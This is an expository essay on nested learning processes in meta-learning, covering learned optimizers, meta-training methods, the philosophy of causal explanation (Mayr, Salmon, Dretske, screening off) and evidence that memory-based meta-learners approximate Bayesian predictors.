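# Nested timescales in meta-learning: which level of learning explains a behavior, and where the chain of origins ends

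## Three nested learning processes and the question of which one explains

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the part of machine learning in which one learning process shapes another. An inner process fits a model to a single task. An outer process runs over many tasks and adjusts the inner one so that it learns the next task faster or better. Psychologists studied meta-learning in animals decades before engineers built it into machines, as Wang recounts in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020). Engineers now apply it to a network's initial weights, the settings of its training algorithm, and the algorithm itself. A training algorithm produced by training is called a learned optimizer.

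When a network is trained with a learned optimizer, its answer to a question depends on what it computes at that moment, on the training run that set its weights, and on the earlier training that produced the optimizer used in that run. Someone explaining the answer could point to any of the three, and it is not obvious whether these are competing explanations or parts of a single one.

### From a hand-written rule to a learned one

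A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. The network turns an input, say an image, into an output, and a loss function grades the output with a single number, lower being better. Training changes the weights so that the loss falls. The basic method is gradient descent. The gradient is the list of slopes that tells how fast the loss would rise if each weight went up a little, and the method moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction. With θ for the weights, f for the loss and α for the step size (also called the learning rate), the rule is

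θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇f(θₜ).

For decades, researchers have written and refined the formulas for this rule by hand. Momentum averages recent gradients, which steadies the direction of the steps. Adam, published in 2015 and still the usual baseline, also rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients.

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, put a neural network where the formula had been:

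θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + g(∇f(θₜ), φ).

Here g is a small network that takes in gradients and puts out weight changes, and φ stands for its own weights. The usual name for φ, meta-parameters, and the name meta-training for the process that sets them, follow Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*. A good φ is one with which training turns out well on average:

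L(φ) = E_f [ f(θ*(f, φ)) ].

Here E_f is the average over tasks f drawn from some task distribution, θ*(f, φ) is the weights that the rule reaches on task f, and L is the meta-objective. The two formulas describe both levels of learning. Inner training changes θ to lower f, and meta-training changes φ to lower L. In practice, Andrychowicz and colleagues added up the loss at every step of the run, because the loss at the last step alone provides very little information for meta-training.

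Their g was a recurrent network, one that carries a memory from step to step, with two layers of 20 units. They applied it to each weight separately, with the same φ but a separate memory for each weight, so that one small rule could train networks of different sizes. On random ten-dimensional quadratic functions and on a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, it beat Adam and other hand-designed rules with tuned learning rates. Meta-training had used runs of 100 steps, but the learned rule still did better than the hand-designed ones over 200 steps. It also did better on a network with 40 hidden units instead of 20, and on one with two hidden layers instead of one. It failed when the network used a ReLU instead of a sigmoid as its activation function, the simple function that each unit applies to its summed input.

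The successes and the failure involved the same rule but differed in how closely the new task resembled the meta-training tasks. A few variations on one small digit classifier are slim evidence about how far learned rules generalize, and later learned optimizers, some meta-trained on thousands of tasks, generalize much further. But the ReLU failure does show that a rule can keep effects of its own training, and that these can determine how another network turns out when trained with it.

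### How meta-training improves the rule

One way to find which direction to change φ during meta-training is to differentiate through an unroll, a stretch of inner training steps treated as a single long computation. Each step uses φ and the weights from the previous step, and the computation ends with the loss. The chain rule then gives the slope of that loss with respect to φ, just as it does for the weights of an ordinary deep network. Andrychowicz and colleagues unrolled 20 steps at a time and treated the inner gradients as though φ had no effect on them, to avoid computing second derivatives. They then updated φ, the learned optimizer's parameters, with Adam, a hand-designed optimizer whose learning rate they picked by random search.

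Long unrolls make learned optimizers hard to train. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* with about the simplest possible learned optimizer, gradient descent with the learning rate as the only meta-parameter. The slope of the final loss with respect to the learning rate contains a product with one factor for each inner step, and if the factors exceed 1 in size, the product grows exponentially with the length of the run. They saw something similar in a small network trained with Adam for 40 steps. When they held all randomness fixed and varied the learning rate only between 0.1469 and 0.1484, the runs began alike but ended in drastically different networks.

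Cutting the unroll short avoids the explosion but biases the result. In another of their experiments, meta-training adjusted Adam's learning rate for a small digit classifier, starting from 0.001, which was close to the best value. With severely truncated unrolls, the rate drifted down, away from the best value, and performance got worse. Truncations of 1,000 steps or more did better for the same total of 10,000 inner steps. Even without truncation, the computed derivatives may first move away from the true ones before they converge. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) analyzes why this happens and finds that leaving the early iterations out of the derivative computation reduces the problem and saves memory.

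Evolution strategies do without derivatives altogether. The procedure adds a random perturbation ε to φ, carries out inner training once with φ + ε and once with φ − ε, and compares the two scores. It repeats this for many random perturbations and then shifts φ in the direction that did better on average. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, give the estimate of the slope as

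ĝ = (1/Nσ²) Σ ε⁽ⁱ⁾ [ L(φ + ε⁽ⁱ⁾) − L(φ − ε⁽ⁱ⁾) ],

where N is the number of runs, σ is the typical size of a perturbation, and the sum goes over the N/2 pairs. The estimate belongs to a slightly blurred version of the meta-objective, which is a help when the original is jagged. The drawback is cost, because a complete inner run buys only one update of φ. Vicol and colleagues cut the run into pieces, update φ after each piece, and keep a running total of all the perturbations applied so far. Weighting each piece's loss by that total removes the bias that truncation would otherwise bring in.

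The φ that meta-training produces depends on the length of the unrolls and the method used to estimate the gradient, so it is rarely just the best rule for the chosen tasks. An explanation that appeals to meta-training has to include these details along with the tasks and the objective.

### What changes, on what data, and how often

Inference, the trained network's computation on a given input, is a third level. The network's weights normally don't change during inference, but the network can still adapt.

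| Process | What changes | On what data | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-training | The meta-parameters φ | Scores of inner runs on many tasks | Once per unroll or piece of an unroll; never after the rule is finished |
| Inner training | The weights θ | Training examples from one task | Once per batch of examples; normally never after the run ends |
| Inference | Temporary values inside the network | The current input | Continually, while the network processes the input |

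The clearest case of all three processes is a language model that is trained with a learned optimizer and then learns in context. A language model is a network that predicts text, and it learns in context when it adapts to examples in its input. For instance, a user shows the model a few invented words with their meanings, and the model then uses them correctly without any change to its weights.

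The first two levels of that case exist. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained an update rule for 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks, with images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. Each unroll lasted 100 to 2,000 steps, and they updated φ every 50 steps, for 100,000 meta-updates in all. They then froze the rule and used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, though they still chose the overall step size by trying several values. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) also meta-trained its rules on four small vision tasks before applying them to language models. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) meta-trained its optimizer on classification runs of 160 steps, then used it to train small language models for 250,000 steps.

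If a model with such a history learns a new word from its prompt, three adaptive processes contribute to its answer. The outermost, meta-training, used thumbnail images and no sentences. Anyone who explains the answer by meta-training must therefore explain how training on those images affects the model's response to text.

Some inference involves no adaptation. A network that labels a photograph, for example, computes an answer without adjusting to anything. In-context adaptation also did not begin with language models. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite work from 1990 in which recurrent networks with fixed weights changed their behavior as they received inputs.

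Keeping the levels separate also takes deliberate design. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) meta-trained an optimizer on around 6,000 tasks and, for tasks with a dataset, split the data into four parts. The first supplied the gradients used to change θ. The second supplied validation losses, which the learned optimizer took as an input during the run. The third was used to score the run, and that score guided the changes to φ. The fourth was held back to test the finished optimizer. Without such a split, information from one level would leak into another. Some mixing remains, though. The 2016 optimizer has a memory that changes at every inner step, so part of its rule changes even while φ is fixed. Counting three levels is sensible if they are distinguished by what changes and on what data, but distinguishing them by update frequency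 alone could give a different number.

### Evolution, lifetimes and the warbler in New Hampshire

Wang describes a similar arrangement in nature, in which evolution works across generations and supplies very general structure, such as basic movements and an intuitive physics. Learning within a lifetime picks up the structure of whole families of tasks, such as how to find one's way around a city. Fast adaptation handles the case at hand, such as finding a certain restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Each slower process gives the faster one a head start. For example, animals are born with a tendency to form place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is at one particular spot, but they learn the map that these cells make up in a given environment.

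The faster process can also influence the slower one. In the Baldwin effect, animals that learn quickly do better, and selection then favors the genes behind quick learning. Meta-training works similarly, since the results of fast inner runs determine how the slow process changes φ. Unlike natural selection, however, meta-training has an objective that somebody wrote down.

The biologist Mayr (1961) raised the question of which process explains a behavior in *Cause and Effect in Biology*. He asked why the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of August 25, and gave four causes that he called equally legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain signals, which the screech owl nesting next to it lacks. The days had grown short enough to make the bird ready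 to leave. And a mass of cold air passed over that day. Mayr called the short days, the cold air and the bird's bodily state proximate causes. He called the lack of food in winter and the genetic constitution ultimate causes, which have a history of natural selection behind them. He held that a complete understanding needs both kinds, and that many heated disputes in biology arose because people were answering different questions without noticing.

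Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes has two levels, but meta-learning in networks has three, so "proximate" and "ultimate" have to be relative terms. Inner training is history relative to a single answer, but it is the immediate process relative to meta-training. Mayr held that the inherited program sets the range of what an animal can learn in its lifetime. A young cowbird raised by another species seeks out cowbirds it has never seen, whereas a gosling inherits only the capacity to attach itself to the first suitable moving thing.

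The word "ultimate" has a further ambiguity. *Proximate and ultimate causes* (Haig, 2013) recommends dropping it, because biologists use it both for a trait's historical causes and for its adaptive function. Learned optimizers support this recommendation. In the truncation experiment by Metz and colleagues, the sequence of meta-updates pushed the learning rate to a worse value than the one it started from. That history explains the final rate, whereas an explanation based on function would have predicted a different one.

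Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) make a broader criticism in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*. They argue that migration is a conveniently simple case because birds do not change the seasons by migrating. The peacock's tail, by contrast, evolved under the preferences of peahens, and those preferences evolved in response to tails. When two things shape each other like this, the immediate cause cannot be cleanly separated from the historical one. A frozen learned optimizer resembles the warbler, since the network it trains has no effect on φ. During meta-training, however, the optimizer and the network influence each other.

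### Origin, constitution and screening off

The philosopher Wesley Salmon's 1984 distinction between two aspects of causal explanation depends less on biology. The etiological aspect concerns the earlier events that led to an event. The constitutive aspect concerns "the internal causal mechanisms that account for E's nature", where E is the event to explain (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*). The same encyclopedia's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) illustrates both aspects with an expanding balloon. The etiological explanation is that the balloon's temperature rose, and the constitutive explanation is that the molecules inside now move faster and strike the skin harder. The same split applies to mental abilities. For example, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats how people come to have a memory for episodes separately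 from how that memory encodes them.

An origin explanation of a behavior describes the process that produced the system, while a constitutive explanation describes the parts and operations that now carry out the behavior. For a trained network, a constitutive explanation would trace how the weights turn a given input into an output. Inner training and meta-training both belong to origin explanations, with meta-training one step further back.

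The two kinds of explanation come into contact through a piece of probability theory. Let A be an early cause, C a later state and E an outcome. C screens A off from E when

P(E | A and C) = P(E | C),

that is, when learning about A adds nothing to one's estimate of E once C is known. The term is Hans Reichenbach's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives a medical example. Unprotected sex leads to AIDS only by way of HIV infection. Among people who already have HIV, those who caught it through sex should be no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it some other way. Two cautions go with the definition. The early cause remains a cause, only a distant one. And an intermediate state screens it off only if the early cause has no second route to the outcome. Laland and colleagues attribute just this structure to Mayr's picture of evolution: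 given an animal's present genes and environment, its traits are independent of everything earlier.

Each process cited as an origin also has an origin of its own. If a network's weights come from an inner run, the rule used in that run comes from meta-training, and meta-training has its own origins. For the 2016 optimizer, these were Adam, the random search for Adam's learning rate, and the people who chose the tasks, who have origins too. This series is the regress of origins.

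### One weight, one step

A very small case brings all of this together. Take a model with a single weight w, which multiplies its input by w, and suppose the correct output is always zero. Half the average squared error is then ½aw², where a is the average square of the inputs, and this is the loss. The weight starts at 1. Inner training is one step of gradient descent with step size η. The slope of the loss is aw, which equals a at the start, so the step leaves

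w = 1 − ηa.

Each task has a = 1 or a = 3, with equal probability. The step size η is the only meta-parameter, and the meta-objective is the average loss after the step.

If each kind of task had its own η, one step would finish the job. A step size of 1 brings w to zero when a = 1, and a step size of 1/3 does so when a = 3. A single η has to serve both. The final losses are ½(1 − η)² and (3/2)(1 − 3η)², and their average is

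M(η) = 7η² − 5η + 1.

The slope of the average loss is 14η − 5, which is zero at η = 5/14 (about 0.357). The average loss there is 3/28 (about 0.107), compared with 1 for no step.

Both methods of meta-training find this value. At η = 0, differentiating through the one-step unroll gives a slope of −1 from the task with a = 1 and −9 from the task with a = 3, for an average of −5. Evolution strategies with a perturbation of 0.1 compare M(0.1) = 0.57 with M(−0.1) = 1.57. Dividing the difference of −1 by the distance of 0.2 also gives −5. The agreement is exact because M is quadratic. If each meta-update subtracts 0.05 times the slope, η goes from 0 to 0.25, then 0.325, then 0.3475, and continues toward 5/14.

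This case also reproduces the explosion that Metz and colleagues describe. After T inner steps the weight is (1 − ηa)ᵀ. With η = 1 and a = 3, the weight doubles in size and changes sign at every step, and after twenty steps its slope with respect to η is about 31 million.

With one step and η = 5/14, the final weight is 9/14 (about 0.643) when a = 1, which is well short of zero, and −1/14 (about −0.071) when a = 3, which is a slight overshoot. This compromise value of η is close to 1/3, the best value for a = 3, because the steeper loss counts for more in the average.

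Given an input of 2, the model whose task had a = 1 returns about 1.29, because it multiplies by 0.643. This constitutive explanation fully accounts for the arithmetic, but not for why the weight is 0.643. The weight has that value because the inner run started it at 1 and took a single step of size 5/14 on a loss with slope 1. Once the starting point, the slope and the step size are known, the history of the step size makes no further difference, so meta-training is screened off. If a person had chosen 5/14 arbitrarily, the weight would have been the same.

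But this inner run contained no task with a = 3. If meta-training had contained none either, the best η would have been 1 and the final weight zero. The final weight is 0.643 because η was a compromise that also had to suit tasks with a = 3, which a record of the inner run alone would not show.

The explanation can be traced back further, to the person who set the probability of a = 3 at one half. If only one task in ten had a = 3, the best η would be 0.5, and the final weight for a = 1 would also be 0.5 instead of 0.643. That person had reasons for the choice, and those reasons came from somewhere too. To explain the 0.643, we therefore have to settle which level explains it (the finished model, the inner run or the meta-training) and what explains that level.

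## The view that the finished mechanism explains the behavior

A trained network with frozen weights is a fixed function. Given the same input, and the same random numbers if it uses any, it returns the same output, no matter who trained it or how. The case for explaining behavior by the finished mechanism starts from this fact. In the notation of screening off,

P(output | input, weights, training history) = P(output | input, weights).

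So two networks with the same weights behave alike, even if they reached them in different ways. The one-weight model reached 9/14 through a step of size 5/14 on a task with a = 1. A step of size 5/42 on a task with a = 3 also ends at 9/14, and a person could type the number in. All three models turn an input of 2 into about 1.29. Similarly, people who download a model's weights get its behavior without running any of its training.

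Defenders of this view can agree that training produced the weights. They claim that training affects the output only through the weights, and that a constitutive explanation, which traces how the weights turn the input into the output, therefore accounts for everything about the output.

Some philosophers would object to the word "alike" because they think history helps determine what counts as a behavior. Slutsky cites a 1995 argument by Enc that certain behaviors and psychological states depend partly on historical properties. On such a view, a network that had the right weights by accident might print a poem but could not recite it from memory, because it never learned the poem. But the screening-off argument concerns outputs, and the printed words would be the same.

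### Reading a learned optimizer

The view would be of little practical use if nobody could work out what trained weights do. Learned optimizers are a good test because they are small and can be compared with hand-designed rules. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks as optimizers and then analyzed how they worked. The networks received only gradients as input, so any familiar technique inside them had to come from meta-training.

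They trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks:

- random linear regression problems
- the Rosenbrock function, a standard test function of two variables with a curved valley
- a network with 8,577 parameters that separates two crescents of points
- a network with 82,250 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits

On each task, the learned optimizer reached a lower average training loss than momentum, Adam and RMSProp (which shrinks the steps where recent gradients have been large). Each of these three used the best of 2,500 randomly drawn settings.

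Any such optimizer consists of a memory h, a rule F that updates the memory, and a fixed set of numbers r that turns the memory into a weight change:

hₖ₊₁ = F(hₖ, gₖ)
θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + r·hₖ₊₁

Here g is the gradient for one weight θ, and k counts the steps. In ordinary momentum, h is a single number, the velocity, but in a learned optimizer it is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues used two tools to interpret the learned optimizer, one of which was the update function. They held the optimizer's memory fixed, varied the gradient, and plotted the resulting weight change. For gradient descent, the plot is a straight line with the learning rate as its slope. Momentum moves the line up or down, and RMSProp changes its slope. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens the ends of the line.

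The other tool was a search for fixed points, memory states that stay put as long as the gradient stays constant. Close to a fixed point, a linear approximation can replace F, and it splits the memory into independent parts, or modes. Each follows the formula

vⱼ ← βⱼvⱼ + αⱼg + constant.

Apart from the constant, this is the formula for momentum, where βⱼ sets how slowly old gradients fade and αⱼ acts as a learning rate. On three of the tasks, the memory settled at a single fixed point, where one or two modes accounted for the dynamics. Moving the memory along the main mode shifted the update function up or down, as changing the velocity does in momentum. In the digit optimizer, several modes contributed to the dynamics.

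Maheswaranathan and colleagues examined one optimizer for linear regression at a stage of training when it performed only as well as momentum. It had a single dominant mode, whose α and β matched the best settings for momentum on that task. When they ran this mode alone, it reproduced the whole network's behavior almost exactly.

The update functions flattened for large gradients, which clipped the updates. Optimizers relied on this clipping more when large gradients were more common. The Rosenbrock optimizer regularly used the flat parts of its update function, while the regression optimizer mostly stayed on the straight part.

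The researchers fed the optimizers gradients of zero to look for a learning-rate schedule. In the regression and digit optimizers, the memory still drifted from its starting state toward a fixed point, without changing the weight being trained. As it drifted, the steepness of the update function rose and then fell, like the learning-rate warm-up and decay that engineers often program by hand.

In another experiment, Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied learning-rate adaptation by holding the gradient at various nonzero values and finding the fixed point for each. On three tasks these points formed an S-shaped curve, with the largest gradients at its two ends, where the update function was less steep. Several large gradients in a row pull the memory toward one end and so lower the optimizer's effective learning rate. RMSProp has a similar effect by a different mechanism. They suggest that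 this partly explains why the learned optimizers did better. In their account, momentum needs a learning rate low enough to handle an occasional large gradient, whereas the learned optimizers can speed up when gradients are small.

They could not explain everything. The digit optimizer's update function bends backward for large gradients, and they did not know what benefit this has, if any. The same optimizer used lower learning rates for biases (the constants that a network's units add to their inputs) than for other weights, but they called this "correlative, not causal". They also had no explanation of how the separate mechanisms work together.

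Later researchers have examined learned rules for reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy learns from rewards which actions to take. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* describes how analysis of one meta-learned rule led to a new algorithm with an explicit formula. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the predictions used by its learned rule reflect upcoming large rewards and how random the policy's future choices will be. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested this rule in tasks with a partner that was also learning. Some of the rule's internal predictions became almost uniform and so carried little information, but their uniformity kept the policy from collapsing.

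*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a very short mechanistic explanation. In one of its games, two players collect coins on a grid, and the learned rule can only multiply the update of REINFORCE, a textbook algorithm, by numbers between −1 and 1. After meta-training, the numbers were all between 0.99 and 1.00, so the learned rule is effectively REINFORCE.

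Most learned rules are harder to interpret. *Adaptive Learning Guided by Bias-Noise-Alignment Diagnostics* (2025) still lists opaque internal states among the drawbacks of learned optimizers. Newer designs leave less to interpret. The type of optimizer that Moudgil and colleagues build on receives momentum and normalized gradients as inputs, so researchers don't have to look for those techniques in its weights.

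### What has to stay fixed

The screening-off argument works at each level, with a different later state at each. After an inner run ends, the final weights θ screen off the optimizer from every later output. One level up, the optimizer's weights φ screen off meta-training from the final θ, provided that the starting weights, the training data and their order, and the length of the run stay the same. For Moudgil and colleagues' optimizer, the step size they chose by trial must also stay the same.

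In the middle of a run, θ and φ are not enough to determine the next step. For example, ordinary momentum on the loss ½w² updates the velocity as v ← 0.9v + gradient and the weight as w ← w − 0.1v. A run that starts at w = 1 with no velocity reaches 0.486 after three steps and 0.227 after the fourth. A new run that starts at 0.486 with no velocity goes to 0.437. The two runs have the same rule and the same weight at 0.486, but their next steps differ because the first run has velocity from its earlier gradients. Once the state includes the velocity, the earlier history is no longer needed to predict the next step.

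Learned optimizers have more of this kind of state. In *Celo* (2025), the rule uses stored averages of past gradients as well as measures of how far the run has progressed. Luo and Li point out that freezing a learned rule's meta-parameters does not freeze the policy, the store of past experience, the optimizer's statistics or the rule's own memory. Anyone who concludes that a "frozen" rule's history no longer matters has to check all of these.

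A summary of the network's state does not screen off its history either. Suppose someone knows only that the digit optimizer uses momentum and that its update function bends backward for large gradients. Learning which tasks it trained on could still improve their predictions of what it will do. The complete weights would make that history redundant, but nobody understands a network by reading them all. The explanations researchers produce are summaries, so a network's history can still be informative in practice.

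If a model keeps learning in use, its state keeps changing, and the learning rule is part of the present mechanism. Lee and colleagues studied such a case in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They froze the agent's learned rule, but it still changed the agent's policy after each of 50 matches. The opponent was a simple learner that followed its own gradient. By the end, the opponent cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in 16.4%. When they replayed the matches with the agent's final policy fixed from the start, the opponent cooperated in 14.1% of rounds.

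The agent's final weights therefore do not explain the opponent's cooperation, which depended on how the agent's policy changed along the way. This is compatible with screening off, because the full state at any match still determines what follows, apart from chance. But that state also includes the opponent's policy and the rule's memory, so it is much larger than one set of weights.

### Triggering and structuring causes

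In 1988 the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes, a distinction that threatens the argument even when the whole state stays fixed. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate it with a friend's garage door that opens as the day gets warmer. The warmth bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. The warmth is the triggering cause. It explains why the door opens now, but not why the thermostat is connected to the garage door instead of to the furnace or the doorbell. The structuring cause is whatever set up that connection. The friend may have wanted to cool the house, let the dog out, or play a joke.

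Dretske's main example was a trained rat that presses a lever when a light goes on. The light triggers an internal state, which makes the paw move. The state came to have this effect because pressing the lever while the light was on had brought food.

In a trained network, the input is the triggering cause, and training is a structuring cause of the path from input to output. This suggests a reply to the screening-off argument, which shows that, given the weights, history adds no further information about the output. But someone who asks why the system is wired so that this input leads to this output wants an explanation of the weights themselves, which the argument cannot supply because it takes them as given.

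Work on learned optimizers gives good examples of what this view leaves out. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could read the values of α and β from the optimizer that imitated momentum. To explain why it had those values, they turned to the regression tasks, for which the best values can be derived mathematically, and showed how α and β changed over meta-training. They also used the task to explain clipping in the Rosenbrock optimizer, which may allow large steps along the valley without disaster when a step lands on the steep ground outside it.

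Lee and colleagues compared rules trained on different games. In Chicken, a player who yields to an aggressive opponent gets 1 point, and one who refuses gets 0 because both crash. Against one aggressive opponent, the rule trained on Chicken yielded and earned 0.98 points per round. The rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma did not yield and earned 0.11. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting scores higher against an opponent who always defects, so the training game plausibly explains the refusal to yield. The rule's weights would show how it refuses, but they contain no record of the game that rewarded refusing.

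### The defender's answer

Defenders can reply that this changes the subject. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, notes that a structuring cause brings about its effect by producing a condition that the effect needs. The friend who installed the wire contributed to the effect only by putting the wire there. It is fair to ask how the weights came about, but the answer explains the weights, and the original question was about the output.

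Ludwig supports this with a thought experiment about a person who came into existence five minutes ago. People would still explain this person's actions by beliefs and desires, although the person has no learning history. Ludwig was arguing against Dretske's theory of reasons for action, but the same argument applies to a network that got its weights by accident. If those weights matched a trained network's, Maheswaranathan and colleagues could use the same methods to find the same momentum and clipping, but they could no longer explain these by the training tasks.

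Ludwig also points out that neurophysiology can supply structuring explanations as well as triggering ones. A defender can go further and count the present wiring as a structuring explanation. The wire from the thermostat to the motor does explain, in one sense, why warmth opens the garage door and does not affect the furnace. A later example of Dretske's supports this. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske (2004) calls moving a computer mouse the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming conditions its structuring causes. Those conditions exist now, so if they count as structuring causes, a network's weights do too.

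Ludwig also objects that behavior is too flexible for learning history to explain much of it. Someone who believes they have been insulted may do nothing, hit back or plot revenge, depending on what else they believe and want. Past training that linked an internal state to one of these responses does not explain the others. Learned optimizers raise the same difficulty. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained their optimizer only on images, so no episode of meta-training rewarded its response to a gradient from text, yet its weights determine that response exactly. Meta-training can have shaped the response only indirectly, through whatever text and image gradients have in common.

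*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a related complaint from many of Dretske's critics. They thought he had explained why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, but they wanted to know how mental states contribute to each individual movement. Similarly, training can explain why a network tends to answer a kind of question in a certain way, but its answer to a particular prompt also depends on details that can be found only by examining the computation.

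These replies succeed for a single output of a frozen network, because the weights and the input explain it fully without any history. They are weaker at explaining why the network is wired as it is. Inspecting the wire shows how the garage door is connected, but not whether someone connected it to cool the house or as a joke, and a defender who treats the weights as structuring causes has the same problem. The defender can insist that origins are a separate topic, but then the explanation covers only this set of weights. Someone who wants to predict how the next rule will behave, after meta-training on a different game, has no weights to examine yet and has to start from the training.

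## The view that the outermost selection process explains the behavior

Before meta-training has produced any weights to inspect, the people running it already know which tasks they will use and which score they will try to improve. For some kinds of learner, that is enough to calculate how the finished product will behave. This is the main argument for explaining behavior by the outermost process. Meta-training adjusts φ according to results, and the score is the same whatever wiring achieved it. Ten successful runs may therefore end with ten different sets of weights and nearly the same behavior. A full description of one set would not explain why the other nine networks do the same thing, but the tasks and the score they share would. (People chose the tasks and the score, so meta-training is outermost only among the automatic processes.)

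The best evidence comes from memory-based meta-learning, in which a network with a memory works through a long series of short tasks. Training adjusts the network's weights from task to task, but within a task the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes. The weights correspond to φ, and the changes in memory correspond to inner training in a learned optimizer. This evidence therefore concerns training and in-context learning, with no separate inner training run between them.

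### What the best learner must predict

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derive what such a network will do if training succeeds. Let z be the hidden setting of a task, such as the bias of a coin. For each task, the training procedure draws z from a distribution P(z), then generates a sequence x of observations. The network gives probabilities for each observation before receiving it. Multiplied together, these step-by-step predictions give q(x), the probability it assigned to the whole sequence. The log loss is −log q(x), which is large when the network gave a low probability to what happened. Averaged over tasks and sequences, it is

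L(q) = −Σ_z P(z) Σₓ P(x | z) log q(x) = −Σₓ P(x) log q(x),

where P(x) is the overall probability of the sequence, Σ_z P(z)P(x | z). The hidden setting drops out because the loss depends only on the sequence. A standard result of information theory splits the last expression in two:

L(q) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ q).

The entropy H(P) measures how unpredictable the sequences are, and no network can change it. The divergence KL(P ‖ q) is zero if q equals P and positive otherwise, so the best possible network has q = P. Its prediction for the next observation is then

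q(xₜ | earlier) = Σ_z P(z | earlier) P(xₜ | z, earlier).

This is the Bayesian prediction, which averages the predictions of all possible tasks, weighting each task by its probability given the observations so far. Nobody programs Bayes' rule into the network, and the network never receives z. Ortega and colleagues call the inference "amortized", meaning that the computation it requires is done in advance, during training. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes the result as a model with fixed parameters that carries out an adaptive algorithm through its activations.

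A coin-flipping example shows how much the best predictions depend on the task distribution. Suppose one network trains on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability, and another trains on coins with every bias equally likely. After a single head, the best predictions for another head are almost the same, 0.68 and 0.67. After ten heads in a row, the first network should predict 0.80 and the second 0.92. The first should never predict more than 0.80, whatever flips it sees, because none of its training coins landed heads more often than that.

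The derivation holds only if the true source is among those used in training, the network is capable of the optimal prediction, and training finds it. Each task must also begin from the same memory state, and the memory must have room for a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything relevant to prediction. For a coin, the numbers of heads and tails are enough. But a more compact summary does not lower the log loss, and Ortega and colleagues point out that different random starting weights can lead to different internal state machines, so the derivation determines a successful learner's behavior but not its internal mechanism.

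### Trained networks and the Bayesian predictor

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten of them, the network predicted observations such as coin tosses. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs and must balance trying both against using the better one. For each task, which lasted 20 steps, they trained ten recurrent networks from different starting weights. The networks behaved differently early in training but later converged on behavior almost indistinguishable from the optimum.

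They also compared the internal states. They trained a separate small network to translate one system's memory states into the other's, then checked whether the translated states gave the same outputs. Translating the trained network's states into Bayesian ones worked well, but the reverse translation did not always preserve the outputs. They suspect that the trained networks store unnecessary detail. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the Bayesian predictor in the same state, with two heads and one tail, but may leave the trained network in different states. The tasks and the score thus predicted the network's outputs better than they predicted its internal states, as one would expect if the loss does not reward a compact memory.

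Even in untrained networks, the states sometimes translated well into Bayesian ones, probably because a large random network ends up in a different state after almost every history. The outputs are therefore better evidence that training had an effect than a good match between states.

More recent experiments use transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained two small transformers, one on each of the two distributions of coins described above. They tested both on coins with biases of 20% and 80%. Over 256 predictions, the loss of the transformer trained on just those two biases was 2.293 bits lower than the other's. The corresponding Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits on the same sequences.

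Feder and Urbanke also predicted an error. They trained transformers on sequences of 64 symbols, where each symbol stood for a pair and the two halves of the pair followed independent patterns. In the test, they scrambled the symbols without signaling this to the network. A Bayesian predictor that still assumed the old code would keep incurring excess loss however long the sequence became. They calculated from the training distribution that this loss would be 2.237 bits per symbol for one group of sources. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's excess loss was 2.309 bits.

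*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) found a similar effect of training history. Its networks learned regression tasks from examples, sometimes with a description of the task. When 90% of the descriptions in training were relevant, the network gave a description a weight of about 0.88, even in a test where every description was relevant. The network's trained parameters determine this value, but the share of relevant descriptions in training explains why it is close to 0.9 rather than 1.

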